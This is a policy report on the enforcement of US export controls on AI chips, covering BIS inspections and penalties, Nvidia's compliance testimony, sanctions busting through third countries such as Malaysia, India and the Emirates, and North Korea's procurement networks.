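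If a company refuses a check, BIS may put it on the Unverified List. Exporters can then no longer use licence exceptions to supply it and must obtain a signed statement for shipments that need no licence. If a host government is blocking the check and keeps doing so for 60 days after the listing, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the Entity List. These threats matter to a business that wants more American goods, but a front company that has already passed on its servers can simply close.

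Even a properly conducted check establishes only that the goods were there on the day. The owner can move them the following week.

BIS has few people to do this work. It completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, and its officers abroad carried out about 88 percent of them. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove told a House hearing in February 2026 that there were only 11 of these officers. If there were 11 throughout the year, each did an average of almost 150 checks, or about three a week.

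The auditors calculated that checks cover less than 1 percent of exported items and concluded that this gives no assurance that the checks reduce the threat. But the percentage is a poor guide to how well checks could cover AI servers, which go in large batches to relatively few buyers. With 1,840 checks a year, BIS could cover many of the biggest buyers if it chose well.

An audit of checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023 found that BIS specialists selected them haphazardly. Many of its criticisms concern methods and software that BIS also uses for other goods. Most specialists interviewed did not know or use the main guidelines for selecting checks. One looked at shipments up to 12 months old, while another went back five years. Specialists searched millions of records largely by hand, which a senior official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack".

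Of the 676 checks in the audit, BIS rated 544 favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified. It often failed to act on bad results. Specialists opened no investigative lead after seven of the unfavorable checks. After the unverified ones, they left 15 parties off an internal watch list and added 19 others only when the auditors asked. In one case, a company that was supposed to receive goods in Hong Kong had no premises there and did not respond to BIS. The officer recommended putting it on the Unverified List, but nobody nominated it, which supervisors blamed on staff turnover.

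BIS is set to get more money for enforcement, though it is unclear how much. It had $87 million in fiscal 2025, while Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers made about $140 million on just three reported deals. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that investigators had more leads than they could handle and asked it to raise enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*. The administration also wants 40 more officers abroad, which would more than quadruple the current number. The added officers could inspect far more buyers, but BIS would still need to choose better targets and follow up on what its officers found.

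### Who has paid, and for what

BIS says that civil and criminal penalties in its cases rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. A few cases account for most of the money. In fiscal 2025, Cadence Design Systems, which makes software and hardware for designing chips, owed 88 percent of the civil penalties and 93 percent of the criminal fines. One fraud case over helicopter parts produced 86 percent of the forfeitures. Kessler said in July 2026 that civil penalties had already doubled that year, but the settlement with Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, more than accounts for the increase.

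The table shows civil penalties in cases involving chip-making technology and ordinary semiconductor products, not AI chip smuggling. It includes the value of the goods where known.

| Company and date | Goods and destination | Value of goods | Civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials, February 2026 | Manufacturing equipment, China | $126 million | $252 million |
| Cadence, July 2025 | Chip-design tools, China | Not stated | $95 million |
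| Integra Technologies, December 2024 | Transistors and related products, Russia | $6.7 million | $3.3 million, of which $1.5 million suspended |
| GlobalFoundries, November 2024 | Silicon wafers, China | $17.1 million | $0.5 million |

Applied Materials paid the legal maximum, twice the value of the goods, while GlobalFoundries paid about 3 percent of the value of its goods. A broker who expected a 3 percent penalty would hardly change his plans, since it would lower the break-even point in the first example above by only half a percentage point.

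The large settlements may well deter equipment makers, which have money to lose and expect to go on exporting for decades. They are much less likely to deter a reseller with an empty office. Penalties can also be slow, even for a large chip manufacturer. Representative Bill Huizenga complained in February 2026 that BIS had still not announced a penalty for TSMC over AI chips that reached Huawei, which he called the worst export-control violation in American history. Reuters had reported ten months earlier that TSMC could owe $1 billion or more.

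Prison sentences have also been far below the maximum. The Super Micro defendants face up to 20 years if convicted. The annual report lists the criminal sentences in BIS cases up to September 2025, except two that the courts sealed, and none was for smuggling AI chips. In the closest case, Lin Chen received four months in prison and a $5,000 fine over manufacturing equipment intended for a Chinese company on the Entity List.

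People who sent electronics to Russia received sentences ranging from probation to 40 months in prison. David Bohmerwald got two years' probation over accelerometers (motion sensors) bound for Hong Kong. The longest sentences on the list were mostly for other crimes, such as gun trafficking, drug conspiracy and fraud. Judges may treat the AI chip defendants more severely because the sums are much larger, but a broker who looked up these sentences in 2025 would not have expected a 20-year sentence.

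### What sellers check

American law holds exporters responsible for what they know about a sale, and ignoring obvious warning signs is no defence. They need to check the parties against the government's lists, ask who will use the goods and where, and resolve anything suspicious before shipping. For a large order of AI servers, that should include checking the buyer's data centre and, since November 2026, the data centre's own customers.

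Compliance checks sometimes work. Prosecutors allege that Matthew Kelly, Stanley Yi Zheng and Tommy Shad English planned to send servers to China using false buyers in Thailand. English allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023, but one company's compliance controls stopped the deal, according to Gerut. The group then tried to order another 500 and failed again. Agents arrested Zheng in March 2026, and the other two surrendered within days.

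A refusal like this protects the chips, but the broker loses very little. He has not yet bought anything, so he loses neither C nor F in the formula and can try another seller. Refusals deter brokers only if sellers report them, so that the next company knows about the attempt or investigators can follow up. Grunewald and Fist recommend that chip companies tell BIS what checks they make and require their distributors to make similar ones. They also suggest that exporters notify BIS whenever controlled chips change owners abroad.

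Sellers have reasons to check their customers less thoroughly than they could. A manufacturer earns the same on a server that is later smuggled as on one that stays in Malaysia. If its sales staff ask too many questions, the customer may go to a competitor. What it learns by investigating can also make a later violation harder to excuse. Fines, lost export rights and bad publicity give sellers a reason to be more careful, but these consequences are uncertain and may come years after the managers involved have received their bonuses.

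The law is weakest on domestic sales. Jack Burnham of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, calls on Congress in CyberScoop's *We're only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg* to require more scrutiny of buyers before the goods reach customs. Such scrutiny would have helped against Hao Global, but probably not against insiders like those alleged in the Super Micro case.

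Paying informants might help in such cases. Grunewald and Fist propose a programme like the one run by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalty. On a $100 million fine, that would be $10 million to $30 million, probably more than a warehouse manager or junior broker could earn from smuggling. An informant could also reveal earlier shipments.

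Companies that want to comply may be getting less help. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) reports that government training and outreach have slowed while penalties have risen. But BIS answered 35,516 phone and email inquiries in fiscal 2025, almost 5,000 more than the year before, an increase that may partly reflect how confusing the rules have become.

### Who ran export compliance at Nvidia

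Two Nvidia executives gave Congress conflicting accounts of who was in charge of these checks. Leaders of two House committees interviewed Jensen Huang privately on 1 December 2026 and Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, the next day. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said afterwards that Huang had named Teter as the person really in charge, but that Teter had said "it really wasn't him". Meeks concluded that Nvidia "had no real person in charge" of export compliance, according to *Nvidia's top lawyer contradicts CEO Huang in interview, US lawmakers say* (2026).

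Meeks was describing closed interviews, and the two men may have meant different things by being in charge. In his written statement to the Senate, Huang described a global team focused on export controls and strong legal and finance departments. Such a team can exist without one executive being responsible for all its decisions.

Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, said Teter "knew all the answers" about Nvidia's customers and their links to China and had contradicted Huang in several places. But he thought the company's controls were better suited to a maker of video-game chips, as Daily Sabah's *Nvidia lawyer says alleged Chinese spy sought job at chipmaker* reports. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said Teter had failed to give clear answers on compliance.

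Huang also told the Senate that the government had never given him a "defensive intelligence briefing" about Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive with whom he had had an affair. American officials have accused her of links to Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies, and Reuters could not reach her for comment. Even if he had no formal warning that she might be a spy, Nvidia had a warning about Megaspeed as a customer, because the Commerce Department asked for its sales records in May 2025. Late that summer Teter phoned Kessler to ask about the investigation, according to unnamed people cited in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's top lawyer Tim Teter heads into lawmakers' grilling on compliance*. Nvidia says Teter did not know about the affair when he called.

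Nvidia's position on smuggling has changed a good deal. In April 2025 it said that it followed the government's directions "to the letter" and that products billed to Singapore went to other places, "not to China", according to NBC Los Angeles' *Nvidia says it follows export laws 'to the letter'*. That could be true of the first delivery even if someone later moved the servers. Huang went further that year and dismissed reports of diversion as "tall tales". Meeks says in Infokava's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang testifies for nearly 12 hours* that Huang has now "admitted under oath" that some Nvidia chips were diverted to China.

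Huang's public statement two days later was more careful. He said he believed that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them or would do so. That could be true even if a great deal of smuggling took place, since brokers first have to convince the seller that they are legitimate buyers. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Senator Elizabeth Warren accusing him at the hearing of having "repeatedly lied" to justify sales to China. His denials of diversion look wrong in hindsight, but calling them lies would require knowing what he had heard at the time. In the House interview he mostly answered that he did not know or did not recall, according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026).

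Nvidia has since created two posts, chief compliance officer and vice-president of global intelligence, and its board has formed a committee to oversee national security and export controls. The chief security officer will report directly to Huang. The company is also using software to detect smuggled chips and plans to hire more compliance officers, although it gave no number or timetable, according to IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang Says US Government Never Warned Him*. Having a chief compliance officer should at least settle who is responsible. The harder test will be whether that person can refuse a billion-dollar order that the sales staff have already promised to fill.

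## Why third countries let the goods through

Nvidia can refuse an order, but once servers have reached Kuala Lumpur or Dubai, only local officials can stop them from going further. Those officials enforce their own country's law, which may not forbid the next shipment. Their country may also profit from it. When the United States and its allies ban sales to a country, their companies leave that market and prices there rise. Traders in third countries can take over the customers, and local ports, warehouses and banks earn fees. A government that helps the United States enforce its ban gives up this business.

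### Trade for profit and aid for politics

In *Busted Sanctions*, the political scientist Bryan Early divides sanctions busting by motive. Usually private firms trade with the sanctioned country for profit, and their government tolerates or protects them. More rarely, a government gives the country aid because it wants the sanctions to fail. Aid is expensive, so Early expects it only from governments that have a strong political motive, money to spare and no profitable way of helping through trade. The Soviet Union and, later, Venezuela under Hugo Chávez met these conditions when they supported Cuba.

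Early's main example of sanctions-busting for profit is the United Arab Emirates. After the United States first imposed sanctions on Iran in 1979, Dubai became the leading place to evade them. It is close to Iran, its merchants already traded there, and its government interfered little with business. American firms used Dubai too. The Emirates formed a defence alliance with the United States in 1994, and the trade then grew faster. Early argues that the alliance gave the traders political cover.

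Much of this trade is legal in the countries where it happens. In 2012 Iran was selling gas to Turkey for lira, which financial sanctions made hard to bring home. Iranians used the lira to buy gold, and Turkey's gold exports to the Emirates rose from $7 million in July to $1.9 billion in August. Emirati rules let each traveller bring in 50 kilograms, so couriers carried the gold on passenger flights. At that limit, the 36 tons they took in August would have needed about 700 trips. From Dubai, the gold could go on to Iran by ship.

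Early tested his theory on 96 cases of American sanctions between 1950 and 2002. *Why Sanctions Busting Leads to Broken Sanctions Policies*, his 2014 essay for Cato Unbound, gives the size of the effects. If even one country greatly expands its trade with the target, the sanctions are 30 percent less likely to succeed that year, so a 10 percent chance of success would fall to 7 percent. If foreign aid rises by about $230 million, success becomes 9 percent less likely and Washington becomes 41 percent more likely to give up. A similar cut makes success 9 percent more likely.

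These figures show that sanctions busting and failure go together, but the expectation of failure may cause some of the busting. Third countries have more reason to join sanctions they expect to work, and to trade with a target they expect to hold out. Success here also means that the United States achieved its political aim, so the results are a poor guide to controls meant only to delay a programme.

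Early also found that sanctions busters tend to have large, open economies, to be near the target and to have traded with it before. American allies are much more likely than other countries to bust sanctions. Britain, Canada and Japan, for example, all traded extensively with Cuba. Singapore and Malaysia partly fit this description, since both have open economies, long-standing trade with China and good relations with Washington.

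### CoCom and the VAX computers

During the Cold War the Western allies coordinated their technology bans through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. It kept common lists of goods to withhold from the Soviet bloc, including computers, microelectronics and parts for nuclear reactors. The Insider lists 17 members, among them Japan, West Germany and Turkey, and six other countries that cooperated, including neutral Sweden and Switzerland. CoCom was not based on a treaty, and each government enforced the lists under its own law. It closed in 1994.

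A good deal of Western technology reached the Soviet Union through American allies. American intelligence identified more than 30,000 pieces of Western production equipment, weapons and military components that Soviet operatives had acquired in the five years to 1982, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Most of the material was American in origin, and most of it came through Western Europe and Japan.

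One of the suppliers was Richard Müller, a West German businessman who had helped the Soviet Union obtain electronics for more than a decade, according to Time. The American government put him on a list of forbidden customers in 1981. Over the next two years, a company he controlled, Deutsche Integrated Time, bought two VAX 11-780 minicomputers from the West German subsidiary of the American manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation. The computers went missing, and American officials could not prove what had happened to them.

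In November 1983 American officials learned that the Swedish container ship Elgaren was carrying more computer equipment that investigators linked to Müller's companies. They told their West German colleagues one day before the ship was due to stop in Hamburg for seven hours. Time's *Last-Minute Bust in Hamburg* recounts that a judge refused a search warrant because the evidence was too weak, and that an appeal panel overruled him as the deadline approached. US Treasury Secretary Donald Regan thanked the West German finance ministry and customs service for detaining the equipment on 9 November (*Letter to Gerhard Stoltenberg from Donald T. Regan*, 1983).

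Swedish authorities stopped another consignment at Helsingborg less than two weeks later, an hour before it was due to leave, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (1983). The Press' *Computer probe* (1983) reported that Digital had apparently delivered the goods to South Africa, and that South Africa and the United States were investigating. Newspapers described the machines as able to guide nuclear missiles. Universities and ordinary businesses also used VAX computers, which made the purchases easier to explain. The same is true of AI chips today.

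Customs officers in West Germany, a CoCom member, nearly had to let the ship go. Sweden was outside CoCom but held the crates while deciding whether they could return to the United States. In Hamburg, at least, officials acted on an American tip about a particular ship. Without one, they had little chance of picking out a few crates, and nobody seems to have stopped Müller's first two computers.

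### What Russia could still buy

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore and several other countries restricted exports to Russia. Members of this coalition later agreed on a common high-priority list of the goods that matter most to Russia's weapons makers. The list now covers 50 types of goods in six tiers. The top tier consists of integrated circuits (chips), and the others include radio equipment, navigation equipment, bearings and computer-controlled machine tools.

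Researchers at the Kyiv School of Economics have followed this trade since the invasion. In *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement*, Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues (2024) used records of individual Russian imports to count imports of the 45 types of goods then on the list and of a wider set of components they considered critical to Russia's military industry.

| Period | High-priority goods, monthly average | Wider set, monthly average |
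|---|---|---|
| January 2021 to February 2022 | $1.04 billion | $3.21 billion |
| March to July 2022 | $0.57 billion | $1.69 billion |
| August to December 2022 | $1.04 billion | $2.41 billion |
| January to October 2023 | $0.93 billion | $2.29 billion |

Russia's imports of high-priority goods nearly halved and then recovered within months. Imports in 2023 were 10 percent below the pre-war average, but that average includes the last three months of 2021, when Russia was stockpiling and imported $1.59 billion a month. Without those months the average is about $0.89 billion, slightly less than Russia imported per month in 2023. Prices had risen by then, so Russia was probably getting fewer goods for its money.

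According to the same records, companies headquartered in coalition countries produced 44 percent of the high-priority goods that Russia imported in the first ten months of 2023, often in factories elsewhere. Factories in coalition countries made only 21 percent of the goods, sellers there supplied 10 percent, and 5 percent were shipped directly from there. Shipments from mainland China accounted for 53 percent, those from Hong Kong for 23 percent, and those from Turkey and the United Arab Emirates for about 5 percent each.

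Hong Kong was even more important as a place to do the paperwork. Companies there made 31 percent of the final sales, compared with 38 percent for mainland China, 7 percent for Turkey and 3 percent for the Emirates. Very little of this trade passed through coalition customs, although nearly half the goods carried a coalition company's name.

The records also show that about $100 million worth of high-priority goods from Dell and about $91 million worth from Super Micro, both server makers, reached Russia in those ten months. The figures do not separate AI servers from ordinary computer equipment. Bilousova and colleagues caution that trade in a company's goods doesn't necessarily mean anyone broke the rules, which contain many exemptions.

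More recent figures suggest that the controls have worked better. In *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026) found that imports of high-priority goods had fallen by more than half for an extended period. In the next edition, Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) put China's share at 75 to 85 percent, up from 25 to 30 percent before the war.

The fall is probably overstated. Russia no longer publishes detailed trade data, so both editions rely on what other countries report exporting to Russia. The Emirates publish no figures by product, and the researchers think China and Hong Kong report less than Russia receives, so they accept that their method undercounts. The older study is better evidence for 2023, when Russia's own records show an almost complete recovery. No equally complete records are available for the years since.

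Russia has found top-tier chips much harder to replace than machine tools. Before the war it bought most of these chips through the Netherlands, about $20 million a month in 2021 and $63 million that December. Hong Kong has since become the largest supplier, but its monthly sales fall far short of the Dutch ones, and many of the chips it sells may be Western products with a mark-up. Machine tools are the only tier in which Russia has increased its imports, mostly by turning to Chinese manufacturers. AI chips are more like the top-tier chips than the machine tools, because a buyer cannot easily find an equivalent from another maker.

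### Shipments through Russia's neighbours

Russia shares a customs union with Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, so goods can move from them into Russia with few checks. Western exports to all three rose sharply after Russia invaded Ukraine. Some of the increase may have had innocent causes, such as faster economic growth in those countries or the arrival of Russian emigrants.

To isolate the effect of the sanctions, Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2023), in *The Eurasian roundabout*, compared monthly EU and British exports of thousands of products between 2017 and 2022. They made three comparisons at once: before and after the sanctions, sanctioned goods and other goods, and the three neighbours and the rest of the world. In simplified form, they calculated

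extra growth = (S − O) in the neighbours − (S − O) in the rest of the world

where S is the growth in exports of sanctioned goods after March 2022 and O is the growth in exports of other goods. A general boom in Kazakhstan would raise S and O together and cancel out. So would a worldwide rise in demand for the sanctioned products.

Exports of sanctioned goods to the three neighbours rose by an extra 30 percent on this measure. The two groups of goods had followed similar trends before the sanctions, which makes it more likely that the sanctions caused the difference. But the increase equalled only about 10 percent of the sanctioned exports Russia had lost from the EU and Britain. The replacement rate varied widely between products and was high for more than 200 of them.

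In a later version, *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions*, Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2024) extended the data to the end of 2023. To check whether the goods had arrived, they compared the exports European countries recorded to each neighbour with the imports that neighbour recorded. About half of the abnormal exports had no matching import. The most likely explanation is that the goods entered Russia on the way to a country such as Kazakhstan and stayed there. In such cases, the country named as the destination may have had no chance to stop them.

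In February 2023, the EU banned the transit through Russia of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses). The missing trade in those goods then fell somewhat more than the missing trade in other goods. Even with the missing goods included, the neighbours replaced only about a tenth of the lost exports. China and Turkey, which had not joined the sanctions, filled more of the gap by selling to Russia directly.

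### The price Russia pays

Chinese sellers charge Russia far more than their other customers for high-priority goods. Risinger and Hilgenstock calculated that this premium reached about 300 percent in 2025, meaning Russia paid roughly four times as much. Russia already paid a premium in 2021, but the premium doubled after Chinese exports of these goods surged in 2023.

However, the premium across all suppliers, measured against world prices, was below 50 percent for most of the war and has recently declined. The two figures can differ this much, even though most of the goods come from China, because they use different benchmarks. China's other customers may pay well below the world price, perhaps because they buy simpler versions of a product, so part of the 300 percent premium may reflect better goods. The researchers say the results depend heavily on method, including how they treat extreme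 prices and combine items sold by number with items sold by weight.

A Bank of Finland study found that the median price of sanctioned Chinese goods sold to Russia rose 87 percent between 2021 and 2024 (reported in Ma 2025, *Despite their ‘no limits’ friendship, Russia is paying a nearly 90% markup*). Chinese exports of ball bearings to Russia rose 76 percent in value but fell 13 percent in quantity, so each bearing cost about twice as much (1.76 ÷ 0.87 ≈ 2). The bank concluded that sanctions had limited Russia's access to critical goods.

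The higher prices also show that profit, one of Early's two motives, drives Chinese sales to Russia. Sellers are charging a political partner several times the usual price, though some of the premium may compensate them for the risk of American penalties. The premium raises Russia's costs and gives sellers a reason to continue.

### Pressure on banks, and the servers sent through India

Washington can change this calculation by threatening the third country's own firms with penalties, known as secondary sanctions. In December 2023 President Biden authorised them against foreign banks that handle payments for Russia's military industry. These banks risk losing access to dollars, which is worth far more to them than the fees they earn from Russian trade.

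India looks like a clear success for this approach. In 2023 it sold Russia $1 million to $10 million a month in high-priority goods, a tier that includes electronic components, navigation equipment and cameras. Risinger and colleagues found that these sales reached $69 million in June 2024 and $137 million in August, second only to China's. In July the US deputy treasury secretary, Wally Adeyemo, reportedly warned India's banks about such trade. By September sales had dropped to $7 million.

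A single company's exports may account for much of that rise and fall. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that Shreya Life Sciences, a pharmaceutical company in Mumbai, had sent Russia 1,111 Dell servers worth about $300 million between April and August. Each server of that model holds eight AI chips from Nvidia or AMD, so the shipments would have contained nearly 8,900. Their timing and value are similar to those in the Indian trade figures, but they can explain those figures only if customs recorded the servers in that tier. In that case, sales might have collapsed even without Adeyemo's warning, because one large order was complete.

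Bloomberg's account rests on trade records, which don't show what the seller knew or who finally used the servers. India had not joined the sanctions, so the sale to Russia did not necessarily break Indian law, but American re-export rules prohibited it without a licence. The declared value was about $270,000 a server, close to the normal price at the time. Either the Russian buyers paid almost no mark-up, unlike on purchases from China, or they paid part of the price in a way that customs did not see.

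If the count is right, the chips Russia received through this one channel amount to about 1 percent of Epoch AI's central estimate of the computing power smuggled into China. They could still fill a substantial data centre, and Russia has far fewer other sources of chips than China.

Better evidence for pressure on banks comes from elsewhere. Chupilkin and colleagues found that rerouting through Russia's neighbours was significantly less common for products that usually depend on trade finance, the loans and guarantees that banks provide for shipments. Malaysia's exports to Russia of bearings, optical parts and similar goods reached $20 million in August 2024 but fell below $1 million a month for most of 2025, according to Risinger and colleagues. Banks may well have contributed to that fall too, though the trade figures alone cannot show it.

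Very little is publicly documented about AI chips reaching Iran. American law bars the sale, but traders in Dubai have decades of experience sending other American goods there, so a route probably exists. The AI chip prosecutions described earlier concern China, however, and no one has published a count for Iran comparable to the estimates for China or the figures for Indian shipments to Russia. A laboratory that needed a few dozen chips could buy them without leaving much trace in trade statistics.

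### What Singapore, Malaysia and China will enforce

Singapore enforces United Nations sanctions and its own export controls, which follow lists agreed by many supplier countries. In February 2025 the minister Tan See Leng told parliament that Singapore had no legal obligation to enforce another country's unilateral export measures, but that the government expected companies there to take them into account where they applied. Singapore also says it won't tolerate firms that use their connection with the city to evade such measures. In the server cases described earlier, its prosecutors brought fraud charges.

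Singapore imposed its own export controls on Russia in 2022, so it does not object in principle to acting without a UN decision. But it had its own political reasons then, because as a small state it was alarmed to see a large country invade a smaller neighbour. Restricting AI chips for China would serve an American aim in the rivalry between the two countries, and Singapore wants good relations with both.

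Malaysia has long said it recognises only sanctions imposed by the UN Security Council. China and Russia can each veto those sanctions, and in 2024 Russia used its veto to end the UN's monitoring of sanctions on North Korea. If Malaysia followed only that principle, it would never have to restrict chips for China.

In July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry began requiring a permit to export, trans-ship or carry through the country any high-performance AI chip of American origin. Companies must notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. The rule rests on Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act, so officers can now stop an undeclared server under Malaysian law rather than American law. They still have to spot the chips, because a smuggler who labels them as ordinary electronics will not apply for a permit. The rule also does not stop Chinese companies from renting chips that stay in Malaysia.

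Malaysia has commercial reasons for the change. Foreign companies are investing heavily in its data centres, which need a steady supply of American chips. If Washington saw Malaysia as a smuggling route, it could cut that supply, and the harm would outweigh the profits of a few traders. Malaysia became subject to the American licence requirement of November 2026 despite its permit rule. Its government may therefore doubt how much it would gain from further cooperation, particularly as China is its largest trading partner.

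China rejects unilateral sanctions. On Russia, it says it arms neither side and controls exports of dual-use goods. Hong Kong's leader, John Lee, said in 2022 that the city would not act on sanctions imposed by individual countries. Under China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021, the government can also act against companies that carry out foreign measures it considers discriminatory, and firms harmed by their compliance can sue them. A multinational distributor in Shanghai that turns away a Chinese customer to comply with BIS rules could therefore be sued in a Chinese court.

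## North Korea: brokers, stolen money and the loss of the UN monitors

China and Malaysia do not recognise sanctions that the United States imposes on its own. They cannot make that objection to the sanctions on North Korea, because the UN Security Council imposed them and its decisions bind every member state. China and Russia voted for all ten sanctions resolutions the Council passed between 2006 and 2017. North Korea still built a nuclear arsenal, and its agents did much of their buying in China.

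### Ten resolutions and six nuclear tests

The table lists the resolutions alongside North Korea's nuclear tests. The magnitudes measure the earthquakes the explosions caused, and each additional unit means ground motion ten times as large.

| Nuclear test | Magnitude | Resolutions and their main new measures |
|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | 4.1 | 1718: bans on major weapons, nuclear and missile goods and luxury goods; asset freezes |
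| May 2009 | 4.5 | 1874: wider arms ban, cargo inspections, a Panel of Experts |
| February 2013 | 4.9 | 2087 (before the test, after a rocket launch) and 2094: limits on banking and bulk cash |
| January 2016 | 4.8 | 2270: limits on mineral exports, inspection of all cargo |
| September 2016 | 5.1 | 2321: cap on coal exports, ban on exporting statues |
| September 2017 | About 6 | 2356 and 2371 (before the test): more names, ban on coal, iron and seafood exports; 2375 and 2397: ban on textile exports, caps on oil imports, expulsion of workers |

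The first five magnitudes come from *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2017), a report by the UN Panel of Experts, which the Council appointed under resolution 1874 to investigate. North Korea also fired more than 120 ballistic missiles in these years, according to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, which 11 governments set up in 2024.

For the first ten years the sanctions were narrow. They covered weapons, the goods for making them, luxuries and a list of named companies, while North Korea kept selling large quantities of coal to China. The Security Council did not ban all coal exports until August 2017, after five of the six nuclear tests. The *Sanctions Special Report* from NCNK, an American non-governmental committee on North Korea, treats the near-comprehensive measures of 2016 and 2017 as a separate phase. A single judgment of the sanctions therefore combines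 two very different policies, and the stricter one began when North Korea already had a bomb.

### From the Security Council to the customs officer

UN sanctions rely on national governments to stop shipments. The UN Security Council decides what to ban, and a committee of all 15 members keeps the lists of forbidden goods and of people and companies whose assets governments must freeze. Each government must then write the ban into its own law, pass the lists to its customs officers, banks and shipping registry, and tell the committee what it has done.

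By February 2017, 76 states had reported on how they were applying resolution 2270, and 116 had not. This was an improvement, since only 31 had reported in the 11 months after the main resolution of 2013. A government can enforce a ban without reporting on it, but during the year that the Panel reviewed, no state told the committee that it had frozen any North Korean assets.

Governments that did enforce the sanctions interpreted the list of banned minerals and its exemptions differently, so a cargo of ore might be illegal in one port and allowed in another.

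Payments were harder still, because one transaction could involve several governments. A North Korean agent might live in one country, work with a citizen of a second and pay through a bank in a third, in dollars that cleared through New York. The first government had to expel the agent, the second had to act against its own citizen, and the third and the United States had to block the money. None of them could see the whole transaction without information from the others.

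The Panel's eight members tried to put such cases together, but they could not search premises or compel anyone to answer. In its 2017 report, the Panel began to state openly when it had "yet to receive a reply". 38 North's *A Familiar Story* (2017) lists Namibia, Angola, Uganda, Tanzania, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Malaysia and China among the states that had left requests unanswered, although China had answered some.

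### Trading companies and diplomats

North Korea does much of its foreign business through state trading companies, which belong to the ruling party, the army or a ministry. One of them, Rungrado, belongs to the party and has more than 10,000 employees. It deals in seafood, vehicles and machinery, and has sent workers to Polish building sites and shipyards. The Panel also named it as the seller of Scud missile spare parts that were flown to Egypt. A bank or freight company that handled Rungrado's seafood trade would have had little reason to suspect a missile deal.

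The Panel traced the Scud shipment through a chain of Chinese intermediaries. The carrier's agent had dealt only with a freight company, which had acted for a man named Liu Zhen Ren. Liu said he had arranged the shipment near the North Korean embassy in Beijing with a man he knew as "Yin", who paid 7,500 renminbi (roughly $1,100) in cash and left no paperwork. The Panel concluded that North Korea had run the deal from the embassy. It also connected a state-linked company to the purchase, but Egypt denied that the company was involved.

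Embassies are useful for this work because diplomats can live abroad for years, and the host country's police cannot search their offices. According to evidence from Angola, Kim Hyok Chan, a diplomat in Luanda, negotiated contracts for Green Pine, an arms company under UN sanctions, to refurbish naval patrol boats. A member state told the Panel that a diplomat in Pretoria had signed a $6 million contract to supply Mozambique with parts for air-defence missiles and to refurbish its tanks. Mozambique had not responded when the Panel published its report.

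### Glocom

The fullest account of a North Korean front company concerns Glocom, which sold military radios from Malaysia. In July 2016 a member state stopped an air shipment from China to Eritrea. Panel members inspected the 45 boxes and found encrypted microphones, antennas, camouflaged rucksacks and radios, some of them with Glocom labels. The rucksacks had North Korean cigarette packaging inside them as stiffening.

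Glocom claimed to operate in more than ten countries, and according to its website it had exhibited at three arms fairs since 2006. But it was not registered as a company in Malaysia, and the Panel found nothing at its listed address. Two registered Malaysian companies acted for it. One was its contact point and the other had registered its website, which went offline soon after the Panel wrote to them.

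The Panel concluded that Glocom was a front for Pan Systems Pyongyang, a company operated by the Reconnaissance General Bureau, North Korea's main intelligence agency. The network bought ordinary electronic components, mostly from suppliers in China and Hong Kong, and had them sent to Beijing or to Dandong on the North Korean border. It then sold finished radios to armed forces abroad. One model cost about $8,000 with accessories and contained five electronic cards worth about $15 in total. Export controls could hardly have caught parts that cheap and common, so the finished radios were much easier to stop. Buying AI servers, by contrast, is conspicuous because a single one costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

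Pan Systems Pyongyang began as an unofficial office of Pan Systems, a Singaporean firm. The firm's director said he had known nothing of the office's activities for ten years. *N.Korea spy agency runs arms operation out of Malaysia, UN says*, a Reuters report carried by Arab News, quotes him as saying that the North Koreans used the company's name but "operate everything by themselves". The Panel doubted his account. It found that the head of the Pyongyang office had visited Singapore seven times between 2014 and 2016 and met him there. He said she came for medical reasons.

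Malaysia had not answered the Panel's questions by early 2017. Defense News' *Sanctioned North Korean arms makers find new cover in Russia's shadow* (2025) reports that Malaysian authorities later told the Panel that "Glocom has never operated in Malaysia". No company of that name was on the register, so the statement may be narrowly true, but the same authorities had helped to track down Glocom's front companies and North Koreans connected with it in Malaysia. The UN Panel of Experts (2019) found Glocom still active around the world two years after its exposure.

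### Ships that change their identity

North Korea needed ships to move coal and oil, which are too bulky to post to a front company. In a ship-to-ship transfer, one tanker pumps oil into another at sea, so no port records the delivery. The UN Panel of Experts (2019) described increasingly sophisticated transfers, in which crews disguised tankers, switched vessels' identities or broadcast false positions. It also criticised commodity traders, banks and insurers for paying little attention to these transfers. Insurers did not monitor the position signals of the ships they covered, although international safety rules require ships to keep those signals on.

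Some ships carried weapons under legal-looking cargo. In 2016, Egypt stopped the Jie Shun, which sailed under a Cambodian flag with a North Korean captain. Officials found 79 crates of parts for some 29,000 rocket-propelled grenades beneath about 2,300 tons of iron ore. The shipping papers described the parts as components of an underwater pump, and the shipper's address was a hotel in the Chinese port of Dalian. The Panel called this the largest ammunition seizure in the history of the sanctions. The case also shows that inspections can work despite a false flag and false papers if officials search the hold.

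### Why more risk brought better brokers

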